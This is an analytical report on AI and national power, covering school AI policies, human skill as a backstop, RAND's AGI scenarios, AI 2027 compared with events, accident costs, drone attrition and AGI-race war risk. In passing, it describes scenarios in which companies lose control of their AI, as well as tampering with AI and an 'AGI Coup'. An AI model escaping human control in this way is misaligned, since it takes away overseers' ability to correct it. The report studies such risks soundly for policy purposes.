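Governments already differ in how they treat AI in schools. In May 2025 China's education ministry issued guidelines that bar primary pupils from using open-ended generative AI on their own and forbid students from submitting its output as their own work. The ministry also wants every pupil to learn how AI works, and the city of Beijing requires at least eight hours of AI lessons a year. According to *the 50 percent problem*, Chinese AI companies disable their products during the national entrance exams.

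The United States has no national limit on students' use of AI, and states and school districts make their own rules. According to Just Security, an April 2025 executive order opened the way for AI in K-12 public-school classrooms. FutureEd reports that many American universities give students free access to premium chatbots, even as their professors warn against using them for coursework.

In September 2025 Estonia started AI Leap, a national programme to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students AI tools and train their teachers to use them. Estonia expects students to use AI anyway and wants them to learn to use it well. Li and colleagues' study of university courses offers some support for this approach, because students learned more with tools their instructors had designed.

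Suppose one country keeps AI out of its schools while its rival lets students use it as they like, and the rival's new workers are 10 per cent less productive as a result. After ten years, average productivity would be about 2.2 per cent higher in the stricter country. But that country would lose most of its advantage if its firms were a year behind the rival's in adopting AI and AI was adding 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, as Anthropic estimated.

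But keeping AI out of schools needn't slow its use at work. Students in the Chinese county took about six months to learn to use chatbots to full effect, while mathematics takes more than ten years to learn. A country could therefore teach the skills that take years first, and AI at the end of schooling, without falling far behind. Its workers would also know more when checking AI's output and cope better if they lost access to it.

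Enforcing a limit is harder, because the Chinese students outsourced their work to AI at home, mostly at weekends, where a classroom ban doesn't apply. China issued its guidelines only a month before the study's data end, so the results don't show whether the guidelines work. To make a limit effective, schools would probably have to move practice into supervised lessons and give less weight to homework marks. That takes teachers' time, which is scarcest in poor countries. A total ban would also block AI tutors that help students learn, so a country might do better to restrict only the tools that give answers.

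### AI that never fails and outperforms every expert

A country has the least reason to protect human skill if its AI is always available and better than its best people. It would not need to prepare for outages, and a doctor who overruled the AI would usually be wrong.

Even so, a weaker expert can improve on a stronger machine if they make different mistakes. Suppose AI misses 5 tumours in 100 and a doctor working alone misses 20. If each looks independently and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1 in 100. If the doctor loses skill and misses 40 alone, the pair misses 2. If the doctor just trusts the AI, the pair misses 5. In this example, it is worse for the doctor to stop looking than to lose some skill. Zhou cites a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, which may mean they were looking less carefully.

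The benefit shrinks as AI improves. If AI missed only 1 tumour in 1,000, the original doctor's check would save 8 patients in every 10,000 with a tumour, and a hospital might reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere. But one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' reactions to new research, warns that a biased AI that nobody supervises could make the same mistake on a massive scale. If every hospital used the same AI, a flaw in it would harm patients across the country rather than only one doctor's patients.

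A country with such an AI could lose most of its unaided skills and still gain on its rivals economically, much as countries did with long division. Mazarr's worry that people would lose the habit of effort might still apply, but it concerns the kind of society the country would become as much as its power.

The assumption that AI will always be available is weakest in a conflict. If a country can't function without its data centres, a rival has a strong reason to attack them. The rival might also try to tamper with the AI itself, and people who had stopped doing the work would struggle to notice. Such a country would have a reason to follow the airlines' example and keep a reserve of people who practise without AI, perhaps a few thousand in each important field. But it would have to pay them to keep doing work that AI does better and more cheaply, possibly for decades in which nothing went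 wrong.

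## Scenario exercises on economic and military power

Analysts use scenario exercises to plan for situations that have no precedent, such as a war that depends on AI data centres or an economy in which machines have replaced most workers. They write several accounts of the future, each with different assumptions, and compare how a country would fare in each.

### How analysts build scenarios

Analysts usually start by listing factors that could affect the outcome, such as the cost of training AI or the chance of a treaty. They then pick two that seem both important and hard to predict, and write a scenario for each combination. Two factors with two possible values each give four scenarios, but five with three values each would give 243, so most exercises hold nearly everything fixed. At the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) varied more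 factors but kept only five combinations, ranging from a plateau in AI's abilities to a rapid take-off driven by self-improving AI.

The choice of dimensions limits what a scenario exercise can show. If a country has the same schools and workers in every scenario, the exercise cannot show whether they affect its power.

A coherent scenario is not evidence that its events are likely. If a scenario depends on six independent events, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. People often find a detailed scenario more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Scenarios are more useful for finding the assumptions a plan depends on, so that a government can watch for signs that one is failing.

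### RAND's eight AGI futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight scenarios for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They drafted the scenarios from published work and revised them after testing them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose futures that would have a large impact, even if unlikely, and assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world.

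The scenarios vary in how centralised AGI development is and in who gains from it.

| Who gains | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its rivals | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

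Pavel and colleagues made the winner one of the two dimensions of their scenarios, so they chose each outcome first and then looked for assumptions that would lead to it. The exercise can therefore show what would have to be true for China to win, but not how likely that is.

The two scenarios in which the United States gains differ mainly over whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In the coalition scenario it helps both about equally, so the American government lets firms and allies use AGI widely. The allies together keep advanced chips from their rivals. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of development. Other countries build comparable AGI more than a year later and put it to use years later. That gap is much longer than the current one, with the best Chinese models only months behind.

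The Cold War 2 scenario assumes that AGI stays expensive, so only the United States and China can afford to lead. They end up roughly equal, which counts as a gain for China because the United States loses its edge. In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China adopts AI faster than anyone else and sells surveillance technology and infrastructure across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. The United States struggles with disinformation, unemployment and unrest, and its growth slows because it tries to do without Chinese manufacturing.

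In the scenario The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and easy to copy, so companies, criminals and radicals all have it, and governments exhaust themselves responding. Both great powers end up weaker, as they do in The AGI Coup, even though one actor leads development there. In The Corked Bottle, a serious accident leads countries to sign a treaty that limits AGI and opens their data centres to inspection, but the United States and China both secretly break it. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, war ends AGI development.

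Human capital plays a small part in the scenarios. The coalition scenario requires the United States to attract the world's best AI researchers, but no scenario varies the skills of ordinary workers. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed mainly AI experts, which may have tilted the scenarios towards technical questions.

The outcome in Authoritarian Advantage depends heavily on assumptions about government. Robots replace low-skilled workers in China and make the country stronger, while automation in the United States causes unemployment and unrest. The technology does much the same thing in both countries, but China gains because its government can contain the disruption and the American government can't. Pavel and colleagues assume this difference without testing it. If the two governments' abilities were reversed, the same AI would favour the United States.

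The centralisation dimension also combines control of computing capacity with access to capable models, and the two have since diverged. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, which looks centralised, even though anyone can download a model only months behind the best. Pavel and colleagues don't give a separate scenario to the outcome in which the United States and China both gain at everyone else's expense, though for most countries that may be the most important one.

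An earlier RAND exercise shows how quickly such assumptions change. In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) wrote that computing power was widely available and that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control. Two years later, control of chips was central to several of the eight scenarios. The 2023 paper also included a "Chinese Surprise" scenario, in which Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research institute announced a breakthrough that shocked the world, though the experts consulted thought a major Chinese advance highly unlikely. The nearest real event came in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company the scenario didn't mention, roughly matched American models but didn't pull ahead of them.

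### AI 2027 as a forecast

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is easier to check because it gives dates. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival month by month until AI far exceeds human ability at the end of 2027. Some of its authors expected the real events to come later. Here is how part of its account of 2026 compares with the measurements described earlier.

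| In the story, during 2026 | In reality, by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster | Anthropic improves its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
| China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity | About 10 per cent |
| The best Chinese company is about six months behind | Open-weight models are 3 to 10 months behind, depending on the test |
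| China merges its companies' AI research into one state-led effort | Chinese companies still release competing models |

This is a good record for a forecast made 20 months ago, though the first row compares slightly different things. The story's figure covers only the speed-up from AI, while METR's includes other causes and starts from a period when AI was already helping somewhat. Small Wars Journal, in an article on future war, calls the timeline "remarkably accurate" so far.

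The scenario's forecasts were more accurate on technology than on politics. Computing capacity and model performance had been following fairly steady trends, which could be extrapolated. Whether China's leaders would merge rival companies was a decision for a few people, and no one could have predicted it by extending a trend.

The events that would decide national power in "AI 2027" are still to come. In the scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's best models early in 2027. By the middle of the year, most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to contribute, so even elite human capital has lost most of its value. In one ending the companies keep racing and lose control of their AI, while in another they slow down and stay in control. Accuracy about 2026 makes the scenario's assumptions about AI progress more credible, but it gives little support to its account of how the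 US and Chinese governments would behave under pressure.

### A runner-up with fewer accidents

In most of these scenarios, the country that gets the best AI first benefits from it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, considers a country that wins the race and then has so many accidents that a more careful rival overtakes it.

The argument starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because nobody can foresee every way small failures might combine. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse, since they act fast and companies are adding them to already complex systems. A Deloitte survey Jackson cites found that only one in five companies using AI had a mature way of governing agents.

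Jackson describes four worlds in which AI brings large benefits but its costs differ. The costs include accidents, deliberate misuse and unrest over lost jobs. They are small in the mildest world, slightly below the benefits in the next, slightly above them in a third, and far above them in the worst. For the two middle worlds, Jackson charts a runner-up that gets AI later than the winner but has 5 per cent lower costs. The runner-up ends up ahead in both.

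The chart has no units, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI gives each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the winner starts five years before the runner-up.

| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | Years the runner-up needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| 96 | 4 | 8.8 | About 4 |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | None, because it is already ahead |

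A 5 per cent saving is decisive only when costs are nearly as large as benefits. If costs are half as large, the runner-up waits a century. Jackson's conclusion therefore depends on AI being very costly, and AI incidents so far have cost fairly little. If AI added 1 per cent to America's output of roughly $30 trillion, it would take nearly 300 accidents a year, each costing a billion dollars, to bring costs to 96 per cent of benefits. Widespread unemployment or unrest could cost far more than that, so the conclusion isn't absurd, but it requires AI to do much more harm than it does now.

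Jackson also assumes that the careful country gets the same benefits as the careless one. If its precautions reduced its benefits by 5 per cent too, its net benefit in the third row would be 3.8 instead of 8.8, and it would never catch up. Jackson also adds up the benefits over time, whereas in Sytsma's simulation an early lead can compound, which would make a head start harder to overcome.

Despite these problems, Jackson identifies a way for human skill to affect national power that the other exercises leave out. Someone has to notice that an AI system is failing, switch it off and do the work until engineers fix it. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that AI users may be worse at finding errors. A country whose workers had this weakness would probably have more accidents and recover more slowly. Jackson assumes the 5 per cent advantage, so the paper doesn't show how much of it would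 come from skilled people and how much from better software or stricter rules.

A careful country may not keep all of the advantage, because accidents can cross borders. In Jackson's two worst worlds, countries, even those that hardly use AI, repeatedly suffer from incidents that others caused. Preparation would still reduce the damage. According to Jackson, neither the American nor the Chinese national AI strategy treats managing AI risks as a source of advantage, though both include measures to reduce them.

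### Cheap machines and the value of soldiers

Military planners face a similar choice between the best system and one that can survive losses. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and six RAND colleagues, 2026) covers quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

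The argument about quantity uses Lanchester's square law, a simple model of attrition from the First World War. It gives each side a fighting strength of

strength = quality × number²

Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example from the study in which 300 excellent autonomous jets fight 950 simpler drones. Each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, so the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The jets destroy only about two drones for each jet they lose because so many drones are firing at them.

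The nine-to-one ratio comes from comparing the Me 262, the German jet fighter of the Second World War, with the American P-51. The RAND team thinks this is about the largest quality advantage one advanced military could have over another. A force three times as large would cancel that advantage.

Such a force used to be expensive, but AI could change that. A robotic fighter needs no pilot, cockpit or ejection seat, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The study estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. A robotic fleet three times the size of a J-20 fleet would therefore cost about 64 per cent as much. This saving disappears if the robot's price rises by more than about 57 per cent, which is quite possible for a military aircraft. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic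 and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also presents autonomous aircraft as a cheaper alternative to crewed ones, but warns about their costs.

The square law assumes that every aircraft can reach the enemy and fire at any target. Cheap, short-range drones might never get near the fighting in a war over the Pacific. The Me 262 is also an imperfect precedent, because Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots by the time it had the jets.

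If the study is right, a country could field a large force without many soldiers, and military power would depend less on population and more on factories. This would help ageing countries, which could replace missing recruits with machines, and countries that manufacture a lot, above all China. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's. At the same rate relative to its size, the American economy would make a billion a year. But many Ukrainian drones contain Chinese parts, which the United States couldn't count on in a war with China.

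### Why local commanders should still decide

The RAND team expects armies to keep mission command even if headquarters has a very capable AI. Under mission command, senior officers set the objective and local commanders decide how to reach it. AI can help headquarters think better, but it can't analyse information it doesn't have, and headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't.

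AI may even make war more confusing. The study describes hypothetical "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to mislead the enemy. Working out the truth from many conflicting sensors is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A side with less computing power could therefore still hide from one with more.

This is a good argument for making decisions locally, but not necessarily for having people make them. An AI system at the front would have the same local information as the officer beside it. Human judgement keeps its value there only if people are better at some of the decisions, or if governments require a person to take responsibility for them.

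For now, an army that uses AI seems likely to need fewer officers but to need more from each. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, expects commanders and their staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* recommends much smaller staffs supported by AI agents. But officers learn judgement partly by doing staff work, so an army that automated this work might later have fewer good commanders.

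Mission command also requires leaders to trust their subordinates, which some governments find difficult. China's armed forces have traditionally kept command centralised. RAND researchers think that adopting mission command could make China's forces more aggressive and less coordinated in a crisis, and would complicate American planning. An authoritarian government might prefer to delegate to AI, which it may expect to be more obedient than human officers.

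Cyber attackers have an advantage now because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. The RAND team thinks AI could start to reverse this by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws, although the AI systems that guard a network would become targets too. If that happened, the world would look more like the coalition scenario than The New '90s among the eight AGI futures, and the American government would have less reason to keep AGI to itself.

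### Fear of a rival's lead

A country might start a war to stop a rival's AI even if that AI would never have given the rival much power. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) consider this danger in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a set of five papers for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one of the papers, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true.

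A simple calculation shows how belief could lead to an attack. Suppose a state can expect to get half of whatever it and its rival are disputing, but only a fifth if the rival gets AGI first. It would lose 0.3 of what is at stake. If q is the chance it gives to the rival getting there, and an attack would reliably prevent this at a cost of c, the attack seems worthwhile when

c < 0.3 × q

If the state would lose 15 per cent of what is at stake by attacking, it has a reason to strike once it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to succeed. If it would lose only 3 per cent through sabotage, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. The formula includes the state's estimate of the rival's chances but not the rival's actual progress.

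James Fearon's paper gives a reason to expect restraint between nuclear powers. An invasion could provoke nuclear retaliation, which would make c far larger than 0.3, so no belief about AGI would justify invading. Fearon doubts that AGI could remove this danger by enabling a disarming first strike. Nobody could test such a strike realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, or help outsiders undermine a society's cohesion.

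Mueller's concern still applies despite this argument, because a leader might wrongly believe that a disarming strike had become possible. Many attacks would also be much less severe than an invasion. A state could hack a data centre, sabotage its power supply or kill a researcher, and then deny responsibility. It is hard to credibly threaten retaliation for such attacks, so Mueller also considers protecting AI facilities better and offering rivals a share of the technology.

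Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI, since uncertainty leads states to assume the worst. She thinks a quick race that rivals could observe might be safer, and that AGI might then help leaders foresee how others would react in a crisis. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes companies and governments careless. External testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months.

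They also expect very different timetables. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He also expected AI to be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That was too early, but progress since then has been much closer to his timetable than to hers. A shorter wait would reduce the long uncertainty that worries Kreps, but it would also leave less time to agree on ways for rivals to observe one another. Her argument depends on that openness as much as on speed, and companies now keep their most useful methods secret.

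Exercises with people playing government officials offer some evidence that beliefs about an AI lead affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would bypass the government's normal procedures. The exercise didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who favour aggressive policies may be more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. The participants also faced no consequences if they were wrong.

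### What the exercises take for granted

The exercises reach different conclusions partly because they start from different assumptions about people, about how AI spreads and about what governments can do.

| Exercise | Human skill | Diffusion | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Top researchers matter, and other skills don't vary | Easy or hard, depending on the scenario | Manages disruption well in some scenarios and badly in others |
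| AI 2027 | Even top researchers soon add little | China catches up partly by theft | States take close control of leading companies |
| Jackson | Not modelled separately | The runner-up gets equal benefits, but later | Can reduce accidents without slowing AI's use |
| Burdette | Local judgement still matters | Both sides can get good enough AI | Armed forces can reorganise and accept losing machines |
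| Kreps and colleagues | Leaders may misread a rival's progress | Uncertain, and hard for rivals to observe | Acts on beliefs that may be false |

Assumptions about how quickly AI will spread affect the risk of war as well as the balance of power. If leaders expect AI to take decades to change an economy, as electricity did, a rival's breakthrough gives them little reason to attack. If they expect it to replace the rival's workforce within two years, waiting looks much more dangerous. Belief in Ding's historical argument would therefore make war less likely, even if the argument turned out to be wrong about AI.

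Several of the results depend on government ability, which is the hardest of these assumptions to check in advance. Jackson's runner-up wins only if its government can make AI safer without making it less useful. The cheap drones in the RAND study win only if generals who have spent their careers buying a few excellent aircraft agree to buy many mediocre ones. Daniels and Chang give the example of European states that declined to copy Napoleon's mass armies, which suggests that generals may refuse even after seeing the alternative work.
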